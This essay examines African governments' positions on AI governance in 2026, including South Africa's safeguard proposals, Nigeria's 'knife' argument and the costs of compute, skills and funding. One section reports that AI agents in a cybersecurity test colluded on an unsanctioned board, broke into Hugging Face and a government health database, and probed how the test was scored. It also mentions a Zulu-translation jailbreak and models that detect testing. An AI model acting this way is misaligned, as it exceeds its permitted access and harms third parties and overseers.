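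African members can already put subjects on the Security Council's agenda. Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, the United States called the second in December 2024, and South Korea planned another for September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France followed in 2026. On 24 November the Council met again to discuss AI and drones in war and how new tools might help with mediation and peacekeeping, allAfrica's *Security Council Live* (2026) reported. A week later Liberia took over the presidency, and Boakai went to New York to chair a debate on protecting civilian seafarers in armed conflicts, according to allAfrica's *Boakai Chairs UN Security Council as Liberia Assumes Presidency* (2026). That was a sensible choice, since Liberia has one of the world's largest shipping registries.

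## South Africa's call for safeguards and Nigeria's case against fear

African governments that want a say in AI rules don't all want the same ones. South Africa asked for common safeguards on powerful AI systems, while Nigeria told the General Assembly that it would not let fear decide its technological future. Both are among the continent's largest economies, so a real dispute between them would make a common African position on AI harder to reach.

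Three South African officials set out the country's position in different settings within two weeks. The most detailed version came from New Delhi rather than New York.

### Ramaphosa's five-part proposal

On 13 September 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa addressed a summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In the official text of his speech, *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, he first listed what AI could do for medicine, education, science and farming. He then repeated warnings from the people who build it about cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass surveillance, lost jobs and systems that humans may struggle to control. "We should therefore neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly," he said.

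Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the South African government's news agency, SAnews, reports that he wanted it accompanied by principles of meaningful human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that get stronger as capability increases, and simultaneous investment in developing countries' own AI. His proposal was only two sentences long, so what follows describes how such arrangements usually work, not a plan he laid out.

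In an independent evaluation, researchers who don't work for the developer test a system and report what it can do. They might ask a model to break into a practice network, or check whether it gives a novice useful help with a dangerous virus. The UN's Scientific Panel only summarises existing research and does no such testing. Testers need skilled staff, a lot of computing power and, ideally, access to a model before its release. BRICS includes China but not the United States, so its testers could try American models on public sale but would have no access to those that American companies keep in-house.

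The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the long debate about autonomous weapons. It usually means that a person understands what a system is doing, can step in early enough to change the outcome, and is accountable for the result. A rule for AI agents might require human approval for any command that deletes data and a working way to shut the agent down. Approval isn't meaningful if one person has to review hundreds of actions an hour, because they will soon approve them all without reading.

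Mandatory reporting would require a company to tell an authority about serious incidents even if nobody outside the company had noticed them. Other developers could then look for the same fault, and governments could check their own systems. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, a definition that Yoshua Bengio requested from the Security Council ten days later. Mandatory reporting is probably the cheapest part of the proposal, and it would benefit even countries with no AI developers.

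AI systems would fall into tiers, with stronger safeguards for more capable systems. A chatbot that answers questions about maize might need little more than an honest description of its limits. A model that can find unknown flaws in software might need outside testing, protection against theft and limits on who may use it. Developers of systems above some higher level of capability might need a government's permission to go ahead. This part of the proposal works only if the evaluation can measure capability reliably.

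The investment in developing countries' own AI would happen at the same time as the rest, so poorer countries would not have to accept the restrictions now and wait years for the help.

BRICS is a weak organisation for such a job. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its members decide by consensus, so China and Russia would each have to agree to have their own companies' systems evaluated. Russia's delegate told the Security Council later that month that each state should decide its own controls.

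### What the comparison with aircraft, medicines and reactors supports

Ramaphosa agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government authority. He said this was already standard practice in aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance. All four industries do have outside oversight, but international bodies play a fairly small part in it.

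| Industry | Who gives permission | What an international body does |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | National or regional authorities certify each aircraft design | The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well states oversee their airlines |
| Medicines | National or regional regulators approve a drug on evidence from trials | The World Health Organization assesses some medicines and vaccines for countries that want to rely on its judgement |
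| Nuclear power | National regulators license each reactor | The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards and inspects nuclear material to detect its diversion to weapons |
| Banking | National supervisors license and inspect banks | The Basel Committee agrees standards that have no legal force |

The comparison supports Ramaphosa's general point. Governments routinely check industries that can kill or ruin a lot of people, rather than rely on companies' good intentions. Oversight doesn't have to stunt an industry either, since many people would be unwilling to fly if airlines certified their own aircraft.

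It gives less support to an international evaluator, because no international body decides whether products in these four industries may go on sale. The closest parallel would be national regulators that follow common standards, but most African governments would then depend on tests that others had run.

AI testing is also less mature. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing should break, then load a real wing until it does. No equivalent test shows that an AI agent will stay within its instructions, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Medicines are perhaps a better comparison, since regulators sometimes approve a drug without fully understanding how it works, based on its measured effects in large numbers of patients. But a drug stays the same after the trial, while users keep connecting AI models to new tools and giving them new tasks.

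Nuclear power can support the opposite conclusion. Critics argue that regulation in some rich countries made reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities kept burning coal, which has killed far more people than nuclear power has. If they are right, a safeguard can lead to deaths by holding back something useful. Ramaphosa didn't address this argument, which is close to Nigeria's worry.

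South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the Assembly that his country is the only one to have voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons programme, and offered this as proof that verifiable disarmament is possible, according to SAnews' *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism* (2026). He was not talking about AI, and the lesson only partly applies to it. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. But the data centres needed to train the largest models are hard to hide.

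### What South Africa asked of the General Assembly

Ambassador Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, South Africa's permanent representative to the UN in New York, said in an interview that AI could have a devastating impact without a framework to guide its development and spread, according to Molobela (2026), in *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, published on 22 September. He wanted the Assembly to issue a statement committing the international community to develop a framework for global AI governance.

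That is a modest request, because governments would be promising to work on a framework without agreeing what goes into it. The statement could still help diplomats start negotiations, which is easier when their governments have already called for them publicly. Nkosi also left the contents open enough for countries with very different views to sign up. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking for common safeguards too, so South Africa had a powerful ally.

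Two days later Lamola delivered South Africa's statement in the general debate, and little of it was about AI. He said Africa's young people were ready to play a key role in AI research and innovation, and in processing critical minerals where they are mined, according to SAnews' *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy* (2026). He also called for stronger African participation in shaping AI governance. Neither of the agency's two reports of the speech mentions guardrails, Nkosi's framework or the BRICS proposal. A week later, the roundup in Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance* likewise described South Africa as wanting a role in research and governance.

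In September 2026, South Africa appeared to support AI safeguards without campaigning for them as it was for an International Panel on Inequality. Lamola explicitly asked the Assembly to back the panel, which Brazil, Norway and Spain co-sponsored. The four governments had held a high-level event the day before and were seeking support for a future resolution. The news agency's reports describe no co-sponsors or draft for the AI framework, though there is still time to find co-sponsors before the session ends.

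### The AI companies' own warnings

Ramaphosa and Nkosi both relied on what AI companies say about their products. Nkosi said technology companies had themselves called for AI development to slow down because of uncontrolled models and "some rogue behaviour by AI systems". allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) noted that Ramaphosa spoke as several leading AI executives were calling for a global slowdown. Amodei had made such a call in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

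Neither South African asked for a slowdown. Ramaphosa said human governance must advance as fast as AI does, which governments could achieve by speeding up governance. Amodei's position is narrower than "slowdown" suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he opposed a general pause but wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. This is close to what Ramaphosa had proposed two months earlier.

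Governments have reasons both to trust and to doubt these warnings. Executives know their systems better than any outsider, and a company doesn't normally gain by telling customers that its product may become uncontrollable. But a warning about an AI system's power also advertises the system, and strict rules can keep smaller competitors out. Independent evaluation would help because governments could check the warnings instead of guessing at the motives behind them.

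### Nigeria's argument

The statement that Vice-President Shettima delivered for President Tinubu has two short paragraphs on AI. They open with "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," according to Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026).

Nigeria argues, as others long have about tools, that an invention does good or harm depending on its purpose and its users' judgement. An attacker can kill with a knife that a surgeon could use to save a life. People can likewise use AI to wage war or to improve healthcare, schools, farming, government and the economy. Nigeria therefore attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. It calls for cooperation and invites the world to work with young Nigerians to direct AI towards humanity's advancement.

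Kashifu Inuwa, who runs Nigeria's information technology agency, said at a side event that week that an AI assistant could help a farmer with little access to expert advice to interpret the weather, understand the soil, diagnose crop problems and find a buyer, according to Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026). Many Nigerian farmers would get no advice at all without such an assistant, while a farmer in the Netherlands could probably call an agronomist, so the Nigerian farmers lose more if fear delays the technology. Inuwa also said that access must mean "agency, not just consumption", which is closer to South Africa's demand for participation than to a plea to be left alone.

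Nigeria said in its statement that it is investing in broadband, digital public infrastructure, research institutions, technology entrepreneurship and what it calls innovation ecosystems. Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, such as identity and payments, on which public services run. *New NIMC law turns identity into critical digital infrastructure* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that a new law adds this infrastructure, digital identity and the encryption keys that let people prove who they are online to the national identity agency's responsibilities. Broadband remains underdeveloped, with 154 million mobile internet subscribers but only 156,662 fixed wired subscribers, according to a July headline in the newspaper THISDAY.

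The list includes nothing about overseeing AI, a gap Nigerian critics had complained about before the Assembly met. In a June opinion piece, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Godwin Agaba Ochube wrote that the country has no binding law specifically on AI. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 governs how people's data is handled, but largely leaves out what an AI system does with it, such as turning down a loan because of a biased score. A July headline in THISDAY, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), suggested that a broader digital law was on its way.

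The government is already using AI. In May it unveiled GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people get government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and other languages. The company Publica AI built it with a federal ministry and Meta. Glory Chidera Madueke warned in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) that parts of the technology may be in use before Nigeria has the policies to regulate it. If GovGuide gives someone the wrong application deadline, a personal data law probably won't help them much.

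### Does the knife comparison hold for systems that act on their own?

The comparison with knives supports more regulation than the statement suggests. A surgeon trains for years, holds a licence that a medical board can withdraw, and works in a hospital that investigates deaths, while an attacker can be prosecuted. Society benefits from knives partly because it regulates the people who use them. Even if AI were like a knife, Nigeria would still need to decide who may use it for what, and who is liable when it goes wrong.

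The comparison works reasonably well for an assistant such as GovGuide, or for Inuwa's farming adviser. These systems answer questions, and a person decides what to do next. They can still mislead well-meaning people, but their effects mostly depend on who runs them and why.

The comparison with a knife works badly for AI agents because they choose their own steps towards a goal, whereas a knife does nothing once its owner puts it down. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cybersecurity test that did not include the break-in. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be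 trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI wanted to measure what its agents could do, a purpose about as benign as a surgeon's, but the agents chose steps that caused harm.

A defender of the Nigerian view could fairly reply that people were still to blame. OpenAI built the agents and failed to isolate them properly, and Nigeria's statement does mention judgement as well as purpose. A dog's owner is likewise responsible for a bite. But we regulate dogs differently from knives, with leads and muzzles, because an owner's good intentions won't always control the animal. If the judgement that matters is the developer's, this is an argument for rules on developers, which is more or less Ramaphosa's position.

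An AI system may also harm people who had no part in using it, as when an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's health database. A similar breach of Nigeria's new identity system would do much more damage.

The claim about distrust is partly right. The United States and China would find it easier to limit dangerous AI if each trusted the other to do the same, and companies race partly because they expect their rivals to. But more trust between people would not have kept the agents inside their test. Governments that distrust each other usually rely on inspection, as South Africa's disarmament illustrates, so distrust is a reason to want an independent evaluator.

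Other parts of Nigeria's statement fit awkwardly with its passage on AI. Nigeria says that no nation can fully protect itself from foreign dangers, and that cyberattacks exploit the gaps between national responses. It also rejects the "false choice" between development and climate action, and asks for money and technology so that poorer countries can have both. Nigeria could have made the same case about AI by accepting common safeguards on condition that rich countries pay for capacity, which is roughly what South Africa proposed.

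### Do strict safeguards cost late adopters more?

Some safeguards do favor established developers. Testing and paperwork cost about as much for a small company as for a large one. If they cost $2 million for each model, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a Lagos company with $4 million would spend half. Established developers also grew before the rules existed and can help write them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to US President Donald Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

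Nuclear arms control gives late adopters another reason for suspicion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-armed, and bars all its other members from having nuclear weapons. If governments set limits on advanced AI that existing developers have already passed, they could create a similar closed club of companies and their home governments, with no African members.

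Ramaphosa's proposal largely avoids the first problem because its safeguards become stricter as models become more capable. No African company is known to be building models near the frontier. A start-up in Lagos or Nairobi that adapts an existing model to diagnose crop disease would fall in the lowest tier, and a few developers in the United States and China would bear most of the cost. But a rule that applied to everyone using a powerful model, instead of only to its developer, would also cover the start-up.

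Late adopters would still be affected indirectly. Developers might raise prices or release models later, and countries that buy all their advanced AI from abroad would have no domestic alternative. A year's delay to a good diagnostic tool does the most harm in places with few doctors. But the tools that would help a rural clinic may not need the most capable models, in which case rules on frontier models would barely affect them.

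Some safeguards cost less for countries that adopt them later. Many African medicines regulators save money by relying on assessments by the World Health Organization or bigger agencies abroad, and they could use AI tests done elsewhere in the same way. A model that gives safe medical advice in English may not do so in Hausa, so they would still have to add some tests of their own, but these language checks would cost far less than building a testing laboratory.

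Weak oversight can also lose companies business. The European Union has for years banned every airline certified in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because it doesn't trust the country's safety supervision. Any airline there that runs its aircraft well loses routes along with the rest. An African company selling AI to foreign hospitals or banks could meet the same distrust if its home country has no credible regulator. In that case, good rules would help it export.

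Strict safeguards conflict with development only when governments apply frontier-level requirements to ordinary products or set limits that prevent anyone new from becoming a developer. Nigeria would have a strong objection to either, but its statement to the Assembly did not raise either point.

### What the two governments share, and what divides them

South Africa and Nigeria differ more in tone than in content. Ramaphosa told BRICS not to fear AI, and Tinubu acknowledged in his statement that it could be destructive. Both leaders named the same benefits in medicine, education and farming, and both want their young people to build the technology. Nigeria did not oppose any specific safeguard and, unlike the United States, did not reject global control of AI. South Africa did not ask anyone to stop using AI. Both countries also support the common African demand for permanent seats on the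 Security Council.

The two countries are divided over how likely a capable AI system is to do serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Nigeria's argument works if such cases are rare and most harm comes from people with bad aims or poor judgement, while South Africa's works if they are common enough, or potentially bad enough, to justify rules before a disaster. The Hugging Face break-in shows that these failures happen with the leading systems, but one incident doesn't show how often they will happen or how bad the worst will be.

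The answer affects who has to make the rules. Nigeria can deal with most misuse through its own laws, but it can't make an American or Chinese developer keep its agents under control. If failures of control are a serious danger, Nigeria needs international safeguards at least as much as South Africa does.

The kind of evaluation Ramaphosa proposed would produce some of the missing evidence. Nigeria has been a BRICS partner country since January 2025, so it could ask to take part. The test results could support its claim that people are too afraid of AI, or reveal problems before it connects more public services to the technology.

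## The demand for benefits, computing power and skills

South Africa proposed safeguards on the condition that poorer countries get investment in their own AI at the same time. Nigeria wanted its young people to build the technology, and the DRC wanted a fund to pay for capacity. African governments sounded much more alike on this subject than on safety.

African leaders reason that rules alone would change little. A clinic without electricity gains nothing from a code on medical AI, and a health ministry that can't test a diagnostic tool has to take the seller's word that it follows the code. African countries would keep buying AI from abroad while supplying its makers with minerals, data and cheap labour. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, a July 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, Guterres warned that without help many countries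 risk becoming "merely consumers of, or resource providers for" technology designed elsewhere. President Boakai of Liberia used almost the same words in September 2026.

The report also argues that a country needs some skills, computing power, data and models of its own before it can take a meaningful part in international talks on AI. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, wanted the Global Dialogue to move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes".

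A country can still benefit from technology it imports. Millions of Kenyans who had never had a bank account now send and save money on imported mobile phones. Imported AI could bring similar benefits, especially since anyone can download and adapt some fairly strong models. The case for building capacity at home is strongest where imported systems work badly, or where nobody in the country can check them.

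### Computing power and electricity

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but 0.6% of its data centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, put Africa's share of data centres at 2%. Both figures could be right if the 2% refers to the number of sites and African sites are smaller than average.

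Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, are even scarcer. According to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* (2025), the continent had fewer than 1,000 of the kind needed for AI development in 2025. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology company, recently launched a 2,000-GPU data centre in Cape Town, which has more than tripled the total if that count was right. Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, thinks this is still far too little, according to Tredger's *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (2026). Cassava sells data centre capacity, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but few people in the field would disagree.

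Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need for research and other complex work, according to a UN Development Programme (UNDP) figure that Qubit Hub cites. Many of the rest rent it from abroad. Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026) found from cloud providers' public listings that the fastest chips are in Europe, the United States and Asia, and that Google offers its own specialised AI chips at no African site. Using these chips means sending data overseas, which adds delay, transfer fees and legal work. The delay hardly matters to a researcher who analyses crop photographs overnight, but it can spoil a voice assistant. Regulators may also have to send real patient records out of the country to test a medical model on them.

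Africa's shortage of computing power for research may be smaller than it sounds. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan computer scientist, estimates that the continent needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 2,000 chips running all year would supply 17.5 million, or seven times the estimated need. If the estimate is anywhere near right, affordable access is a bigger problem for African researchers than the number of chips on the continent. But the estimate probably doesn't cover public services, and a government assistant that answers millions of people a day would use far more.

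Electricity is a harder problem. About 600 million Africans have no reliable supply, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Data centres need constant power, and their owners have to burn diesel when the grid fails. Chislett said that 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 megawatts. In Kenya, one such group of data centres would use about 4% of the national peak demand of roughly 2,400 megawatts. Africa Confidential reported in August that a flagship Kenyan project had stalled, and took this as evidence of the gap between plans for giant data centres and what African grids can carry.

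A smaller data centre wouldn't strain the grid much, but poor electricity supply also limits who can use AI. Someone who can't charge a phone can't use an AI assistant, wherever the data centre is. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper found that AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, but that the gain could be negligible if they don't, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026).

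The African Development Bank's forecast is much higher. It projected up to $1 trillion in extra output across Africa by 2035, News Ghana reported. The IMF's 4% comes to about $80 billion, since sub-Saharan Africa's economy is worth around $2 trillion a year. The two forecasts cover different areas and may count the gains differently, but a finance minister deciding how much to borrow for AI would be wise to plan on a figure closer to the IMF's.

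### Languages, skills and institutions

Language models learn from text and recordings, and most African languages have far less of either than English does. A model trained on little Hausa makes more mistakes in Hausa, and its safeguards may also fail more often. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that they could often get past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by translating a harmful request into Zulu. Newer models have probably improved, but a government that relies on English tests wouldn't know by how much.

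A Google-funded hub run by Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, aims to expand AI access to more than 40 African languages, according to Tombe and Kilungu. Africa has around 2,000 languages, but most of the population speaks at least one of the largest few dozen, often as a second language. Nigeria and Rwanda are among the countries creating data sets in local languages to train models, according to the World Bank's *From the margins to the center*. Governments are also digitising their records. Without digital records, AI systems for public services have little local information to use.

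Skilled people are scarce as well. Qubit Hub estimates that Africans make up 1% of the world's AI specialists and that about 3% of all AI specialists work in Africa. The estimates don't fit together well, but both are far below Africa's share of the world's population. Many specialists leave because there are few AI jobs at home, and half of the Scientific Panel's African members appear to have left. The jobs are also concentrated in a few countries. News Ghana reported an African Union commissioner's figure that Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa received over 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in early 2025.

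At a 2024 meeting on African AI governance that the World Bank described, one participant said, "We can't regulate what we don't know." Regulators need people who can examine how a model works, and they have to compete for them with companies that pay several times as much. Kenya aims to train 300,000 public servants in digital skills and AI, but most of them will presumably learn to use AI tools rather than audit them. Training costs less than chips, but trained engineers, unlike data centres, can move abroad.

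Institutions are the hardest part of AI capacity to measure. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries, most of which are in Africa, had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members, according to the United Nations. More strategies have appeared since, and Qubit Hub counted at least fifteen African countries with one by late 2025. But many governments with a strategy have no clear plan for carrying it out.

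Tombe and Kilungu point out that the government may misuse AI itself. During Kenya's 2024 protests against a tax bill, activists built a chatbot that explained the bill clause by clause. Meanwhile, networks of accounts spread pro-government messages with AI-generated images, and the government ordered an internet shutdown. Giving a ministry more chips and engineers wouldn't have protected the protesters, who needed courts and watchdogs that the ministry couldn't overrule. African governments have obvious reasons to avoid discussing this risk when they ask the UN for help building AI capacity.

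### What 1,000 AI chips would cost

Cassava's plans give a rough price for AI computing in Africa. In 2025 the company announced that it would spend up to $720 million on 3,000 GPUs in South Africa and then 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, Qubit Hub reported. That is up to $48,000 per GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment and buildings. Chislett's figure for electricity works out to 2.5 megawatts per 1,000 GPUs. The table assumes that the equipment lasts five years and that electricity costs 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, which is optimistic for many African countries.

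| Cost of 1,000 chips | Working | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, equipment and buildings | $48 million spread over 5 years | $9.6 million |
| Electricity | 2,500 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.10 | $2.2 million |
| Total | | $11.8 million |

This leaves out staff, repairs and interest. If a government borrowed the $48 million at the rates President Ruto complained about at the Assembly, interest would add roughly $4 million to $8 million in the first year.

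The cost of 1,000 chips is high for a small country like Rwanda. African governments have a long-standing target of spending 1% of national income on research, which most miss. If Rwanda met the target, it would spend about $150 million a year, and the chips would take 8% of that. The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which works on health, education and farming, opened in October 2025 with a little over $15 million from the Gates Foundation. That grant would cover the chips for about 15 months.

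The sum is small for the continent as a whole, though. The 1,000 chips would supply 8.76 million GPU-hours a year, more than three times the 2.5 million that Gitau estimates Africa needs. Each hour would cost about $1.35 if the chips were always in use and about $2.70 if they were idle half the time. Even at the higher price, 2.5 million hours would cost less than $7 million a year.

Rwanda would therefore probably waste money if it bought 1,000 chips for itself, but ten countries sharing them could keep them in use. Two civil society coalitions want to go further, with "a global facility for public compute" that researchers in developing countries could use, according to Third World Network. The United Nations suggests that the least prepared countries start with a small amount of local computing power and rent the rest.

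None of this would be enough to join the leading AI developers. On the same assumptions, 40,000 chips would cost about $1.9 billion to install and $470 million a year, and Chislett pointed out that this is a very small number by American standards. An African university with a few hundred chips can adapt an existing model to Amharic or check how it handles the language, but it can't train a model that rivals the best ones.

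### Who would pay whom

African leaders often ask for a fair share of AI's benefits without specifying what they want. They could mean at least five arrangements, and who pays would depend on the arrangement.

| Form of benefit-sharing | Who pays or provides | Who receives |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for data | An AI developer | Whoever supplies the data, such as a broadcaster, a hospital or people who record their voices |
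| Cheaper access | An AI or cloud company, through a discount, or a donor that covers the difference | Schools, start-ups and public services |
| Technology transfer | A developer or its government, in models, training and know-how | Universities, companies and regulators |
| Local processing | Buyers of minerals or data, who pay for more of the work to happen in the country | Refineries, data centres and their workers |
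| Taxation | A foreign AI company | The treasury of the country where it makes sales |

Cheaper access is the easiest to get because companies gain from it too. The United Nations suggests that companies could provide services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talent. Software companies have long offered students discounts, and both approaches work because people keep using what they learned on. But a country could come to depend on a discount that the company is free to withdraw.

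Technology transfer would do more for a country's independence, but it would require companies to help potential competitors, and Tombe and Kilungu found that the UN had set up no mechanism for it. Some private arrangements exist. In June, African AI companies signed seven partnerships with Italian and European industry under a G7-backed programme, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). The discussions covered an offline voice assistant, which would be more useful than a faster chip to the 1.2 billion people without a reliable connection.

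An African government can tax AI companies without waiting for a developer or donor to agree. Kenya already taxes foreign companies on digital sales to its residents, and it could tax AI subscriptions the same way. But companies may pass the tax on to their customers, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies.

Under the UN's alternative, large technology platforms would voluntarily give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions to a fund for AI capacity. Each $1 trillion of transactions would raise between $100 million and $500 million. The UN compares this to the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and several other governments made the airline charge compulsory, while a voluntary contribution gives each platform a reason to let its rivals pay.

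### Is data like cobalt?

African leaders fear that AI will repeat a familiar pattern, in which their countries have for generations exported raw materials and imported finished goods. Ruto rejected a future in which Africa exports raw minerals while others manufacture, in his *Opening Statement by His Excellency Hon. William Samoei Ruto* (2026) to a summit in Nairobi in May. At a roundtable during the Assembly's high-level week, President Tinubu of Nigeria urged African countries to process their minerals instead of exporting them raw, allAfrica reported.

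The best-known version of the comparison with data came from outside Africa, when Prime Minister Philip Davis of the Bahamas told the Assembly, "This is colonisation by data," according to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). He called data the newest raw material in the global economy and argued that digital platforms take information from developing societies and return versions of their identities shaped elsewhere. Tonga warned that Pacific data, biodiversity and traditional knowledge could be used in new technology while the islands received little in return.

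The comparison works well for how value is added at each stage of production. A company that labels medical scans in Accra earns much less than the one that sells the finished diagnostic tool. If more of the work happened in Ghana, more of the wages and experience would stay there, just as refining cobalt in the DRC keeps more of them in that country.

The comparison between data and minerals is weaker when it comes to bargaining power. In 2025 the DRC stopped exporting cobalt and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled within the year. A government could do something similar only with data that nobody else has, such as hospital records or recordings of a language that is rare online. A developer that wants a good Hausa assistant needs recordings of Hausa, but Nigeria couldn't control the supply because people also speak Hausa in Niger, Ghana and Cameroon.

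Unlike minerals, data can be copied. A tonne of cobalt goes into one batch of batteries, but a collection of Hausa recordings can train ten models in the same week and still be in Nigeria afterwards. However, Nigeria can't take back the copies it shares, and once a few are in circulation, hardly anyone will pay for another. Developers have already trained on much of what Africans have published online, so governments can't now withhold it.

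Copying also weakens the argument for local processing. Only one country can refine a given tonne of cobalt, but a Californian company can train a Hausa model on the same recordings that a developer in Abuja uses. Nigeria could forbid the export of the data, but then its own start-ups couldn't use the chips abroad that most African developers rely on. Local processing is still worth having for the skills it builds, but it doesn't give a country control of the product.

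In most African countries the state owns the minerals underground and can sell the right to mine them. Medical records, however, concern the patients, and a government that sold them as a national resource would be treating its citizens roughly as Davis accuses the platforms of treating small countries.

African countries can also benefit from how easily data is copied. If each country collected health data from its own clinics and shared it, all of them would have the whole collection. African ministers promised open African data sets and data practices that lead to "equitable benefits" in the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, which they signed in Kigali in April 2025 (AI Expo Africa, 2025). These aims conflict, because OpenAI can use an open data set as freely as a start-up in Kigali can. A licence could charge only large foreign companies, but it is hard to prove from a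 finished model what data its developer trained it on.

Genetic data may be a better comparison than minerals. Laboratories can copy a plant's digital gene sequence endlessly, and tracing a drug back to one country's plant is difficult. In 2024, governments agreed that companies which profit from such sequences should pay a small share of their profits or revenue into a common fund, without tracing each sequence. The payments are voluntary, which is a serious weakness. But a similar fund for AI would avoid disputes over whose recordings improved which model, and would probably bring African countries more than selling their data separately.

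### Pledges and payments

Since 2025, governments, companies and foundations have announced very large sums for African AI. The money is easier to find in the smaller announcements.

| Fund or project | Sum announced | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund, from the Kigali declaration | $60 billion | No named contributors or timetable by January 2026 |
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1 billion to $3 billion proposed in 2025, then a $3 billion target | No sign of a launch or payments by late November 2026 |
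| Cassava's data centres | Up to $720 million | A 2,000-GPU site in Cape Town |
| Rwanda AI Scaling Hub | Just over $15 million | Open since October 2025 |

The Africa AI Fund is by far the largest. Officials from 52 countries signed the Kigali declaration, which states that a $60 billion fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. The two African UN members that did not sign were Tanzania and the DRC, which later backed the UN's fund instead. The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* more cautiously describes "ambitions to raise" the money. Nine months later, News Ghana found no agreed formula for contributions and no clear structure for the council meant to oversee the fund.

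It is unclear where $60 billion would come from. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, and some governments that had promised money for AI were cutting spending on health and education. Ruto argued in Nairobi that Africa has plenty of its own capital, with over $1 trillion in pension and insurance assets. But pension funds need returns, and the United Nations says returns in the countries with the least AI capacity are often too low to attract enough private investment. African savings are therefore more likely to pay for a data centre in Johannesburg than for one in Bangui.

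The UN designed a fund for countries that investors avoid. It would give grants for basic skills, data, computing power and models, and could release the money as each country met agreed targets. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, so the method is well tested. In Delhi in February, Guterres set the new fund's target at $3 billion and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

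If African countries received all of that over three years, each would get about $18.5 million a year, enough to run about 1,500 chips if it bought nothing else. The real amount would be smaller because the fund is meant for poorer countries everywhere.

In July, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. At the Global Dialogue earlier that month, he called public funding for AI "a rounding error", Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. *Objective 5.9* of the UN's tracker for the Global Digital Compact lists one financing milestone as complete, which was to submit the report on how to raise the money.

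Cassava has bought chips, though perhaps later than it intended. It planned to have 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by June 2025, and the 2,000 in Cape Town may be part of that order or a separate project. The investment is commercial, so customers will have to pay for the computing power.

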